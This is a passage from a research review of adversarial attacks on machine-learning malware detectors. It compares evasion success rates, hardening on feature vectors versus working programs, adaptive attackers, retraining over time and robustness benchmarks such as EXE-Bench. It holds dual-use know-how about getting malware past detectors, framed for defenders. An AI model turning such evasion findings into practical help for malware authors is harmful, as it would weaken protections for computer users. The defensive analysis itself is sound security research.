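The researchers left out any program whose original made fewer than 20 requests in either run, because a few differences in a short sequence produce a large distance. That is reasonable statistically, but it means the functional rate doesn't cover the programs that do least in a sandbox, and some of those may be hiding their behavior there.

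The rate also depended on the detector under attack. The table shows the results when the researchers set each detector to flag 1% of harmless programs. The last column multiplies the two before it. This multiplication is better justified here than in the Android audit, because the researchers tested only programs that had evaded detection.

| Detector under attack | Raw success rate | Functional rate | Corrected success rate |
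|---|---|---|---|
| Network that reads raw bytes | 99.4% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Network that reads the program's code and call structure | 94.3% | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| Network that reads only which functions call which | 85.0% | 97.0% | 82.4% |

On the raw figures, the raw-byte network is the weakest by five points. After the correction, the network in the second row is slightly weaker, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from about 14 points to five. Running the modified programs can therefore change how detectors compare. The remaining differences could be due to chance, since each functional rate comes from about 300 programs.

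### Watching the damage happen

None of these comparisons shows directly that the malware achieved its purpose. Song and colleagues came closer in a small test of 30 ransomware programs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. They altered the programs to evade the static part of three commercial antivirus products, then ran them on machines protected by each product.

Two of the products blocked the programs when they started to run. On machines with the third product, all 30 programs encrypted the files and displayed their ransom demands, so the changes had not broken them. The third product detected all 30 when it could consult its vendor's servers.

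Ransomware is unusually easy to test in this way because its damage is immediate and visible. It takes longer to confirm that a program still sends stolen passwords to a server that has gone offline, or still waits for an instruction that never comes. For such malware, researchers have to rely on traces, which can show only the behaviour that the sandbox or phone triggered.

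## Can tests on feature vectors stand in for tests on real programs?

Building and running every altered program is slow. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) timed several attacks on a Windows malware detector. A standard method that changes only the feature vector took 0.002 seconds per example. An attack that edited the program and checked in a sandbox that it still worked took 45 seconds, more than 22,000 times as long. To avoid this delay, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues designed AutoRobust to alter sandbox reports instead of programs.

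Speed matters most to defenders who want to harden a detector through adversarial training, because they need thousands of examples and often a fresh set after each round. Vector attacks can also be more thorough because they can try any combination of features, while an attack on programs can try only the edits that somebody has written software for. A detector may resist those edits and still be vulnerable to others.

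But an evasive vector may not correspond to any program, so Herzog and colleagues regard attacks on vectors as giving only a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can achieve. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe their winning entry in a competition that scored Android detectors separately on altered vectors and altered apps. Their detector beat the next-best entry by up to 266% on vectors and up to 217% on apps. It ranked first on both tests, but only five entries met the competition's limit of 1% false alarms, so this is weak evidence that one test could replace the other.

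### What an evasive vector proves

Pierazzi and colleagues worked out how tests on feature vectors relate to tests on real programs. They use Ω for the rules that an analyst can express as limits on the feature vector. These rules are looser than the ones real programs must meet.

The first theorem gives a necessary condition. A working program can evade the detector only if some change δ obeys Ω and brings the feature vector's score below the threshold t. This is because the vector of any working variant obeys Ω. So if no permitted vector evades the detector, no working program does either.

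Their second theorem proves the converse, that an evasive vector guarantees an evasive program, under a much stronger condition. The attacker must be able to make every change that Ω permits exactly, without side effects. Malware authors rarely can, though they may still evade a detector without meeting this condition.

A corollary covers attackers who can control some features exactly but not others. If the search changes only the features they control exactly, any evasive vector it finds corresponds to a working program.

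### A bound that defenders can use

Suppose a detector adds up feature weights and flags any program that scores 3 or more. A malicious program scores 6, and the rules allow the attacker to add features but not remove any. If all the harmless-looking features that the program lacks have a combined weight of −2.5, its score can't fall below 3.5. The defender can therefore show, without building any programs, that no working variant within those rules can evade the detector.

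Now suppose the missing features have a combined weight of −3.5, so the lowest reachable score is 2.5. Some feature vector evades the detector, but the test can't establish whether a working program does, because that depends on the side effects of adding those features.

The corollary can settle some of these cases. Suppose the attacker can add some of the features without any side effects, and their combined weight is −3.2. The score then falls to 2.8, and evasion is certain. If their weight is only −2, the score reaches 4 and the question stays open. The lowest score among working variants always lies between two values that need no working programs to compute:

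lowest score over all permitted changes ≤ lowest score over working variants ≤ lowest score over changes the attacker can certainly build.

A defender can stop testing if the left-hand value is at or above the threshold, and should start repairing the detector if the right-hand value is below it. The defender needs tests on programs only if the threshold falls between the two values.

The left-hand value must be the true minimum, which is easy to compute for a linear detector but not for a neural network. The assumed rules must also allow everything that attackers can do, or the guarantee is false. In the example, the analyst may have assumed that the malware can't lose a certain feature of weight 1. If an attacker finds another way to do that feature's job, a program whose score seemed unable to fall below 3.5 can reach 2.5. Allowing impossible changes is safer, because it can only make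 the bound more pessimistic. An analyst who is unsure about a feature should therefore assume that attackers can change it.

### Hardening PDF detectors in both spaces

Hardening is a different use of vectors, and the theorems don't establish whether it will work. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017; final version by Tong and colleagues, 2019) was an early and careful attempt to find out, using four research detectors for malicious PDF files. Two detectors recorded which paths through a document's tree of objects were present, out of 6,087 possible paths for one and 961 for the other. The other two used the same 135 properties of a document's content and metadata, such as how often certain keywords appear. One kept the values as numbers, and the other recorded only whether each was zero.

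The researchers attacked each detector, added the evasive examples to its training data as malware, retrained it and repeated the process. In one version of the experiment, the examples were real PDF files that still behaved maliciously in a sandbox. In another, they were vectors x′ chosen to minimise

f(x′) + λ × (squared distance between x′ and x),

where f is the detector's score and λ sets the penalty for moving far from the original. The researchers then attacked every hardened detector with real PDF files, starting from 100 malicious documents that they had kept out of training. The table shows how many of the 100 attacks failed.

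| Detector | Before hardening | Hardened on real files | Hardened on vectors | Hardened on vectors with some features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, 6,087 features | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Structure, 961 features | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| Content, 135 numbers | 2 | 96 | 100 | not tested |
| Content, 135 yes-or-no values | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

Hardening on vectors helped the structural detectors, but much less than hardening on real files did. For the content detectors, hardening on vectors worked as well or better. The last two rows show that the choice of features also matters a lot. Reducing the same 135 properties to yes-or-no values stopped every attack before any hardening. This fits the argument by Gimenez and colleagues that defenders should deal with adversarial examples in the feature mapping.

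Retraining on feature vectors did not work better than retraining on real files, even though vectors can represent every change a real file allows and more. One reason is that the distance penalty kept the vectors close to the originals, while the attack on real files could insert whole objects freely. When Tong and colleagues lowered the penalty, robustness rose only slightly and the detector did noticeably worse on ordinary files. The vector attack could also delete the features that came from the harmful code. Retraining then forced the detector to flag vectors with nothing malicious left in them, which probably helped it little against real attacks and made it worse at recognizing harmless files.

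The last column of the table tests a remedy. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if the attacker can't change it on its own without destroying the malicious function. An example is the path to a script that runs when the document opens. They found eight conserved features among the 6,087, seven among the 961 and four among the 135 yes-or-no values. Then they repeated the vector attack with the extra rule

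x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every conserved feature i.

This rule, based on a few facts about what malware needs, closed most of the gap. The number of failed attacks rose from 62 to 87 for one structural detector and from 70 to 100 for the other. Both detectors also did better on ordinary files than after hardening without the rule.

The results depended on the choice of conserved features, though. When the researchers fixed only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, the larger structural detector stopped all 100 attacks, but the smaller one stopped only 53, fewer than with no features fixed.

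### Attacks the defender did not train on

Tong and colleagues also tested the detectors against attacks that had not been used to harden them. One of these attacks, which only adds features to malware, reduced most of the detectors hardened on real files to 0% robustness, while those hardened on vectors with conserved features stayed at 100%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers never turned that attack's vectors into PDF files. They considered the attack realistic because adding objects to a PDF is easy.

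Another attack targeted the content detector's conserved features by exploiting a bug in the software that computes them. This hid the features from the detector without changing what the malware did. A detector that used only the conserved features went from stopping every attack to stopping none, so a bound that treated those features as fixed would have been false. The detector hardened on vectors with conserved features still stopped 98% of these attacks, because it had learned to use other evidence too. The numerical content detector stopped about 30% after hardening on real files and 100% after hardening on vectors.

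These results favour hardening detectors on feature vectors, as long as the vectors reflect a few basic facts about malware. The defender who trained on real files learned to resist one attacker's methods. But the evidence covers only PDF files and one family of models, and later studies of programs had less favourable results.

### Where unrealistic examples fail

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared hardening on realistic and unrealistic examples in three fields, using the same number of examples for both kinds. In text classification, they hardened a language model on sentences with swapped characters, such as "pKorly" for "poorly", and attacked it by replacing words with synonyms. In botnet detection, where a model looks for hijacked computers in network traffic, they compared hardening on vectors that ignored the rules of network traffic with hardening on vectors that obeyed them. In malware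 detection, they hardened a random forest on altered vectors or on altered Windows programs, and attacked it with altered programs.

The table shows how often each model still gave the right answer under the realistic attack. The text and botnet rows each come from one of three datasets.

| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
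| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For malware, hardening with two other vector attacks did slightly worse than no hardening, at 75.4% and 75.8%. The better of the two attacks followed every rule the researchers had written for Windows files, so following the rules wasn't enough. Increasing the number of vectors from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

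The features each attack changed explain these results. In the botnet data, realistic and unrealistic attacks both relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one network port. In the malware data, the attack on programs changed 266 features in every example, many of them related to the system functions a program imports. The vector attack that obeyed the rules changed almost nothing except how often certain byte values occurred, perhaps because those changes satisfied the rules most easily.

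Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions of the two kinds of change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets but only 0.39 for malware. On average, changes to real programs moved the vector 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless example, while vector attacks moved it only 0.02 times that distance. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0 beside the 42 and one of 629 beside a 0.02, but an average of 0.02 can't have a standard deviation of 629 with the number of distances measured. The two standard deviations were probably swapped, in which case a few extreme programs account for much of the 42.

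The malware experiment also put vector attacks at a disadvantage in other ways. A random forest has no gradients, so the researchers created one set of vectors by attacking a neural network trained as a stand-in. All the vector attacks made very small changes. Vectors from an attack that targeted the forest directly and made larger changes might have been more useful for training it.

The 95.2% also needs some caution, because the researchers used the same attack for hardening and testing. In the PDF study, detectors hardened that way often failed against other attacks. The text experiments are more reassuring, since hardening on one kind of synonym replacement protected about as well against another.

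### Where realistic examples fail

Bostani and colleagues tried to explain such contradictory results using Rubik, a framework for varying one part of adversarial training at a time. They trained more than 1,000 Android detectors over six months, using two datasets, three kinds of model and two feature sets. One feature set was small and dense, while the other was large and sparse, with features ranging from permissions to network addresses, most of them absent from any given app.

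Bostani and colleagues hardened the models on vectors or on realizable examples, meaning changes that an actual app could have. The realizable examples came from two attackers, one with complete knowledge of the detector and one with none. The tests used the same two attackers. The table shows the robust accuracy that they attribute to hardening their neural networks. The vector rows use the more helpful of two vector attacks, and the limit is the maximum number of features that could change.

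| Feature set | Limit | Hardened on | Against the informed attacker | Against the uninformed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, sparse | 50 | Vectors | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| Large, sparse | 50 | Informed attacker's changes | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| Large, sparse | 80 | Vectors | 36.3% | 50.9% |
| Large, sparse | 80 | Uninformed attacker's changes | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Small, dense | 90 | Vectors | 47.8% | 61.0% |
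| Small, dense | 90 | Informed attacker's changes | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| Small, dense | 50 | Vectors | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| Small, dense | 50 | Uninformed attacker's changes | 86.0% | 84.8% |

On the large feature set, realizable examples protected at best against the attacker who had supplied them, and hardly at all against the other. Feature vectors gave moderate protection against both. On the small feature set, the uninformed attacker's changes gave the best protection against both attackers. Bostani and colleagues suggest that blind exploration covers a small space well, while an attacker who follows the detector's weights keeps returning to the same weak spots.

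Networks hardened with one of the vector attacks were usually less robust against the uninformed attacker, who had different edits available, than against the informed one. A test on real programs with a single attack can therefore miss weaknesses, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector.

Hardening a linear model on feature vectors reduced its F1 score on ordinary apps from 86.1 to 72.6 with the large feature set and from 71.3 to 51.8 with the small one. Hardening it on realizable examples left both scores almost unchanged. Neural networks' scores fell little or not at all with either method. Bostani and colleagues attribute the linear models' losses to vectors that no app could have, which push the boundary between malware and harmless apps into the wrong place. They also cite work by Lucas and colleagues in which hardening with unrealistic examples made raw-byte detectors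 adequately robust but considerably less accurate.

### Testing the changes that programs can undergo

Together, the three studies suggest that hardening works when the training examples change the features that later attacks will change. Realism helps only if it does this. Training on the informed attacker's examples, which were realizable, left a network almost defenceless against another attacker. Character swaps and impossible network traffic gave some protection because they pushed the models in roughly the right direction. Bostani and colleagues checked this by plotting how often each feature changed during hardening and during attacks. Where protection carried over to a new attacker, many of the same features were important in both hardening and the attacks.

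Two older conclusions now look too broad. Tong and colleagues found that hardening detectors on feature vectors generalised well, but it had no effect for Windows malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that if a few unrealistic examples don't help, adding more never will. In Rubik, however, neural networks often became more robust as the share of feature vectors in their training data grew. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested a random forest for malware, so their conclusion may hold for that model but not for others.

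A compromise between the two kinds of test is to record how each available edit changes the features, as Pierazzi and colleagues did for their Android attack, and then combine the recorded effects without building new programs. Bostani and colleagues generated their realizable examples this way, which cut the time per example from over 200 seconds to about one second. Even at that speed, a single pass through the data could take 15 hours when training a neural network. The recorded effects are estimates for any new program and cover only the edits somebody has tried, so researchers still need to build and run a sample of the modified programs.

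Those sample runs need strict tests. Tong and colleagues traced an earlier study's report that every attack on one PDF detector succeeded to a bug that made the software score the wrong feature vectors. Rubik's informed attacker used the add-only attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which did poorly in the stricter tests in *DroidBreaker*. If some of the evasive examples in Rubik would not have run on a phone, the detectors were harder to evade than its figures suggest.

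## Does robustness last when the attacker adapts?

Defenders usually choose the attacks they test a hardened detector against, but a real attacker can study the finished defence and choose a different attack. Rullo describes a Windows detector whose developers trained it only on adversarial programs and then tested it with the same attacks that had produced those programs. Bostani and colleagues list 14 earlier studies that judged adversarial training by attacks that may have been too weak or that couldn't be carried out with real programs.

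### Three demands at once

An adaptive attacker may have to satisfy three demands with one set of changes. The malware detector's score must fall below its threshold, the program must get past any second detector that looks for signs of tampering, and the malware must still work. If g is the second detector and τ its limit, the attacker needs a program z′ such that

h(φ(z′)) < t, g(φ(z′)) ≤ τ, and z′ behaves like z.

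Progress on one requirement can undo progress on another. In a made-up example, a malicious app scores 6 on a malware detector, which flags anything at 3 or above, and 1 on a tampering detector, which flags anything above 4. Each harmless-looking addition lowers the malware score by 0.5 but raises the tampering score by 0.5, because few genuine apps combine such features. The attacker needs seven additions to get past the malware detector but can make only six before the tampering detector flags the app. The attacker must therefore find additions that lower the malware score more than they raise the tampering score, and some of those may conflict with the app's own code.

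Every trial version must also run, because a broken program is worthless to the attacker even if it evades both detectors. Hiding something can also create new evidence. *PAD* (2023), which presents a defence for Android, notes that an app can conceal some of its calls to the operating system, but only by making other calls that the paper's detector records.

The second detector may have been installed for another purpose. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied tools that pick out files unlike the training data, so that analysts can label them and keep the main detector up to date. In most of the experiments, analysts inspected the 500 most unusual files out of several thousand, so they would still catch malware that the main detector had passed if it was among those files. Some changes that fooled the malware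 detector worked poorly against these tools. The researchers also assumed that attackers can only raise feature values, and that in one Windows dataset only 17 of 2,381 features can change without breaking the file. In their Android data, they let attackers add any of 16,978 features.

### Eight detectors against an informed attacker

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested how much a second detector helps once the attacker knows about it. They attacked eight Android detectors, all built on neural networks that take the same 10,000 yes-or-no features as input. One had no protection, two had adversarial training, and four had a second detector. The eighth, PAD-SMA, is the main defence from *PAD* and combines both kinds of protection.

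The table shows each detector's false-alarm rate before any attack, then the share of malware vectors that evaded it. Where there was a second detector, any vector it flagged also counted as caught.

| Defence | False alarms | Attacker unaware of second detector | Informed attacker, up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | – | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
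| Adversarial training (AT-rFGSM) | 6.5% | – | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| Adversarial training (AT-MaxMA) | 9.6% | – | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| Second detector (KDE) | 5.5% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Second detector (DLA) | 4.3% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Second detector (DNN+) | 6.2% | 61.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Second detector (ICNN) | 10.6% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Both (PAD-SMA) | 10.4% | 3.3% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

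The four detectors whose only defense was a second detector gained almost no protection from it. The typical successful attack changed four features, the same number as against the unprotected network.

An attacker who ignored PAD-SMA's second detector typically changed two features and was caught 97% of the time. An informed attacker had to work harder, typically changing 13 features, but still evaded PAD-SMA 94.6% of the time. A defender who tested only against the first attacker would have greatly overestimated PAD-SMA's robustness.

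*PAD*'s own tests had been much more encouraging, with 15 attacks that could change any number of features succeeding less than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi argue that earlier evaluations ran attacks for too few steps, with the same settings for every defence. Many attacks also produce fractional values, which must be rounded for a detector that uses yes-or-no features, and crude rounding weakens the attack. One well-known attack succeeded against PAD-SMA 8.3% of the time with an older rounding method and 36.8% with a better one. Much of the defence's apparent strength had therefore come from a poorly adapted attack.

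The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison between defences. One attack in the evaluation succeeded 32.8% of the time against AT-MaxMA and 69.1% against PAD-SMA, so a test using only that attack would make AT-MaxMA look far safer. PAD-SMA was harder to evade with each of the other six attacks.

*PAD* also came with mathematical support, which helps explain why researchers might have trusted it. The second detector has a convex shape, which under certain conditions gives the attacker's search a single peak to climb. The search used in training should then come close to the strongest possible attack. The theorem bounds the share of the possible gain that this search misses by

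exp(−(T / d) × r),

where T is the number of search steps, d is the number of features and r is a constant below 1. With 10,000 features and 50 steps, the number *PAD* gives for comparable attacks, the bound is above 0.995. The theorem therefore allows the search to miss more than 99% of the possible gain. The search may do much better in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Even a perfect search would show only that the network had trained on the strongest examples, and it might still misclassify them.

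The more robust detectors also raised far more false alarms. PAD-SMA flagged 10.4% of harmless apps, over three times as many as the unprotected network. Setting its threshold to reduce false alarms enough for real use would probably make it easier to evade.

All of these results, like *PAD*'s 16.55%, come from feature vectors, not working apps, so the large gap between that figure and the 94.6% reflects the strength of the attacks rather than their realism. The evaluation can't show how much harder a real attack would be if it also had to keep the app working.

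### Separating the changes from the choice of changes

*REPLICANT* (August 2026) limits the attacker to changes that correspond to real edits of Android apps. It calls the list of available changes the capability set and the method of choosing among them the strategy. Earlier studies often introduced a new list and a new strategy together, so nobody could tell which was responsible for the results. A strategy might look better only because it had more changes to choose from.

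The researchers therefore gave the competing attacks the same list of code fragments taken from harmless apps, except one that didn't scale and so got a shorter list. They also included an attacker who picked changes at random. Each attacker practised on a stand-in detector and then had 20 attempts per app against the target detector, learning only whether each attempt was flagged. The tests covered seven detectors, three feature sets and 1,764 pairings of stand-in and target.

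The learned attack evaded the target for 78.8% of the malware on average, compared with 65.2% for the strongest of the three earlier Android attacks. The random attacker reached 59.4%, about three-quarters of the learned attack's rate, and beat one of the earlier attacks. Much of the success therefore came from the list itself. A defender who saw only the learned attack's success rate might overestimate how much its strategy contributed.

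A longer list helps only if the attacker can use it well. In a smaller test, the success rate of the attack with the shorter list fell from 51.8% to 34.7% when it was given the full list, while the learned attack's rate rose from 76.6% to 95.5%.

Adapting to the detector's output also made the attack more successful. Only 43.3% of the malware altered to evade the stand-in got past the real detector when submitted without further changes. The learned attack exceeded that rate within three attempts on average, so a limit on attempts would have to be very strict to be effective.

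The 78.8% covers only malware that all seven detectors caught before the attack. Even without any attack, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed about 64% of the malware from 2022.

### Computed features instead of finished apps

The researchers used recorded effects of each code fragment on the features, as the Rubik experiments did, and didn't build or run the altered apps. This let them run 379,680 attack evaluations, which would have been impractical with finished apps. They argue that every result is still achievable because each fragment corresponds to a real edit, and they ruled out combinations that would clash.

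The 78.8% is therefore an evasion rate for predicted apps. If the 64% functional rate from the *DroidBreaker* audit also applied here, about half of the malware would both evade detection and work.

The predicted features may also be wrong. When the auditors built apps with the earlier attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, an average of 20.7 features changed for one detector and 26.6 for another, compared with predictions of only 5.0 and 13.3. A detector hardened on predicted feature vectors may therefore face real apps whose vectors are somewhat different. Comparisons between attacks are more reliable because nearly all the attacks used the same predictions, though an attack that makes more changes would probably break more apps.

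### Training against the stronger attack

The researchers next used the attacks to harden the seven detectors over 15 rounds of attack and retraining, like those in AutoRobust. Here the attackers had full access to the detectors, which all used the same feature set. The table gives the average attack success rate after hardening.

| Attack used for hardening | Tested with the learned attack | Tested with the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues |
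|---|---|---|
| Learned attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Attack by Pierazzi and colleagues | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening with the learned attack brought both averages below 17%, including against an attack not used in the training. Hardening with the weaker attack gave much less protection, even against that same attack. The weaker attack always picks the change that looks best at the moment, so it keeps returning to a small part of the list, while the learned attack tries many combinations as it trains. Detectors hardened with the learned attack were therefore trained on a wider range of altered malware.

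Individual results differed widely from the averages. Even after hardening with the learned attack, one network still let through 51.2% of the malware altered by the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. Hardening also lowered the average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4 to 74.8. Over three years, it raised the average F1 score from 26.7 to 29.5, perhaps because the altered malware gave the detectors more varied examples to learn from.

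### When the attacker gains new changes

All of these attackers used the list of changes that the defender had trained on. To test attackers with a longer list, the researchers hardened the detectors again with only half of the changes. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. As the researchers returned the other half in steps, the success rate rose, reaching 91.3% with the full list.

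Detectors hardened with the weaker attack started at 49.5% and ended at 96.1%. The choice of training attack therefore made a difference of 41 percentage points when the attacker had nothing new, but only about five when the attacker could make twice as many changes.

This was a fairly mild test, since the attacker only added more code fragments of the same general type and did not remove suspicious features or encrypt the app. The detectors had apparently learned to resist particular additions but not additions in general. A monotonic detector of the kind Gimenez and colleagues describe would have withstood every new fragment that only adds features, though with some loss of accuracy.

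The researchers conclude that defenders must keep repeating the training as attackers find new changes. They also say their success rates depend on the list of changes they used, and finding the strongest possible list remains an open problem.

### Retraining over time

Detectors need regular updates anyway, so the researchers compared five ways of maintaining them from 2022 to 2024. In a monthly update, a detector learned from 400 newly labelled apps. The table shows averages over the whole period.

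| Maintenance | F1 score | Success of attacker with full access | Success of attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates that include newly altered malware | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F1 score but did little against attacks. They also removed much of the robustness of already hardened detectors, probably because the new training data contained no altered malware. Adding altered malware to each update preserved the robustness and nearly all of the F1 gain, lowering F1 by less than one point.

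In this test, however, each attacker kept the strategy it started with, while the defender kept updating for three years. An attacker trained directly against the hardened detectors had succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker here. The two tests covered different periods, but the gap suggests that 0.6% is far too low an estimate for an attacker who also updates.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) instead attacked each month's updated model. Their detector turns Windows files into images and learns from 500 newly labelled files a month. They tested it with two attacks. One can slightly change every pixel, whether or not a program could produce the resulting image. The other, from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, edits the program itself. The table shows averages over five months in 2024 and three limits on false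 alarms.

| Hardening | Pixel attack | Program attack | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| On altered pixels | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| On altered programs from the latest month | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| On altered programs, old and new | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each kind of hardening worked only against its own attack, and Li and colleagues conclude that robustness is specific to a particular pairing of detector and attack. Hardening on altered pixels left the detector no safer from edited programs. The pixel results matter less for defenders, since most of the altered images probably correspond to no working file. Hardening on edited programs from the latest month cut that attack's success by more than half with almost no loss in detection, and the researchers recommend it as a defense against this attacker.

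Adding older altered programs to the training data reduced the attack's success by only two more points, while cutting detection of ordinary malware by more than half and taking 77 times as long as training without any defence. Hardening against more examples of a known attack can therefore have large drawbacks and little benefit. Li and colleagues suggest running separately hardened models together and flagging a file if either one does, so that an attacker would have to evade both with the same changes. They haven't tested this yet, and it could increase false alarms.

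## Should an attack be measured by its size or by the kinds of change it allows?

Li and colleagues hardened one version of their detector by training it on images in which each pixel's value had changed by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Pixel attacks of that size then succeeded 3.2% of the time, but attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by 8 steps. Training on the larger changes lowered that figure to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware, compared with 66.6%.

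A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what limit the testers set, and researchers disagree about what to limit. Many benchmarks and mathematical guarantees cap the number of bytes or features an attack may change. Other researchers consider size almost irrelevant for malware and limit only the kinds of change. Herzog and colleagues, for example, let the attacker add any amount to an app, as long as every feature string of the original remains.

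### The case for and against counting bytes

Changes to images are usually kept small so that a viewer won't notice them, but malware has no viewer to deceive. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that a file with 100 changed bytes is not necessarily more conspicuous than one with 10. Gimenez and colleagues add that most methods with guaranteed robustness assume a small change, a limit that malware authors don't have to respect.

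Nasr and colleagues still reported the number of bytes changed. They studied a network that sorts files by type and sends each one to a specialised scanner. Their attacks on the undefended network could eventually succeed every time, so the success rate alone couldn't show how vulnerable it was. Counting bytes showed that hardening the network helped, since changing 13 bytes misled the undefended network in 90% of cases, while changing 50 misled the hardened one in only 20%.

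Another argument for measuring size is that larger changes take more effort. Yang and colleagues cap the size of changes because attackers have limited resources and want to avoid attention. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that many attacks make small edits one after another, so the total change grows with the time the attacker spends. This argument is reasonable for those attacks but much weaker for attacks that add content in bulk, since adding a megabyte may take hardly more work than adding a kilobyte.

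### Detection at each budget

In EXE-Bench (July 2026), Ponte and colleagues avoided choosing a single cap. For each budget ε, they define the detection rate as the share of altered malware that a detector still catches when the attack has changed at most ε bytes. They measure the change as the edit distance between the two files, counted in bytes. Plotting the detection rate against the budget gives a curve, and its area becomes the robustness score:

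R = (area under the curve) ÷ (largest budget).

A score of 1 means that the detector caught everything at every budget. Here is a made-up example with two detectors.

| Budget | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 MB | 90% | 60% |
| 2 MB | 80% | 60% |
| 4 MB | 40% | 60% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives detector A an area of 0.95 + 0.85 + 1.20 = 3.00, and dividing by 4 gives a score of 0.75. Detector B has an area of 0.80 + 0.60 + 1.20 = 2.60 and a score of 0.65. If the testers extend the budget to 8 MB and neither detector's curve falls any further, A's score drops to about 0.58 and B's to about 0.63. B now scores higher, although neither detector has changed.

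This matters for EXE-Bench because its largest budget is the largest change that any of its attacks made to any file, so a heavier attack could change the ranking. The area also doesn't show how large a change it takes to make a detector fail. A detector that drops to 50% after the first kilobyte and stays there scores about 0.5, as does one that declines evenly from 100% to zero. On a scale of 4 MB, the first 4 KB account for only about a thousandth of the score. The curves are therefore more informative, and Ponte and colleagues publish them for the six most robust detectors.

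### Thirty detectors, one ranking

Ponte and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on about 750,000 Windows files from 2017 or earlier. Each detector's overall score is the average of four scores, which measure robustness, accuracy on files from the same period as the training data, accuracy on files from 2019 to 2022, and speed. For the robustness score, they altered 5,000 malicious programs. The attacker could see the detector's score for each file and had up to 500 attempts per file. Both accuracy scores use F1. The speed score is e^(−t), where t is the average time in seconds to judge one file on an ordinary processor. The table shows six of the 30 detectors.

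| Detector | Overall | Same period | Later files | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on hand-built features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Network reading 100 KB of the file | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Same network, voting over chunks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Network reading up to 2 MB | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Network that treats the file as an image | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
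| 100 KB network, voting over copies with deleted bytes | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The boosted trees did best on every measure except speed, and they still took only about 0.14 seconds per file. Accuracy in the ordinary test did not predict the other results well. The 2 MB network matched the trees on that test but lost most of its detections under attack. Of the five networks in their original form, four had robustness scores between 0.01 and 0.18.

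Ponte and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge, built into the features, still matters for Windows malware. Their comparison of 30 detectors supports this less firmly than that number suggests, because 24 of them were certifiable versions of just four networks. Only one detector used hand-built features, and it was also the only tree model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the features from that of the model type.

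The runner-up's robustness may also be overstated. The 100 KB network ignores everything outside its window, and Ponte and colleagues suspect that much of the content their attacks added fell there. Those bytes would have counted towards the budget without helping the attacker, so a count of changed bytes can overstate how severely an attack tested a detector. Two of the three kinds of attack changed the beginning of the file, which this network reads, but they altered a few kilobytes at most. Only the third kind, which inserts whole sections taken from harmless programs, added megabytes.

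Speed also affects the ranking a lot. When speed is ignored, the 100 KB network with deleted bytes rises from 22nd place to 4th. A defender who can wait several seconds per file would therefore rank the detectors differently from one protecting an old laptop.

### Certificates from damaged copies

Most of the certifiable detectors did poorly in EXE-Bench, although each comes with certificates, or proofs that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict on a given file. The proofs depend on smoothing, which decides the verdict by a vote over many damaged copies or fragments of the file.

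In the version that Huang and colleagues developed, the defender deletes each byte at random with probability p, classifies what is left, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose an attacker changes r bytes. The chance that the random deletion removes all of them is p^r, and the attack has no effect on those copies. In the worst case, every other copy switches its vote to harmless. If a share μ of the copies voted malicious before the attack, the share afterwards is therefore at least

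μ − (1 − p^r).

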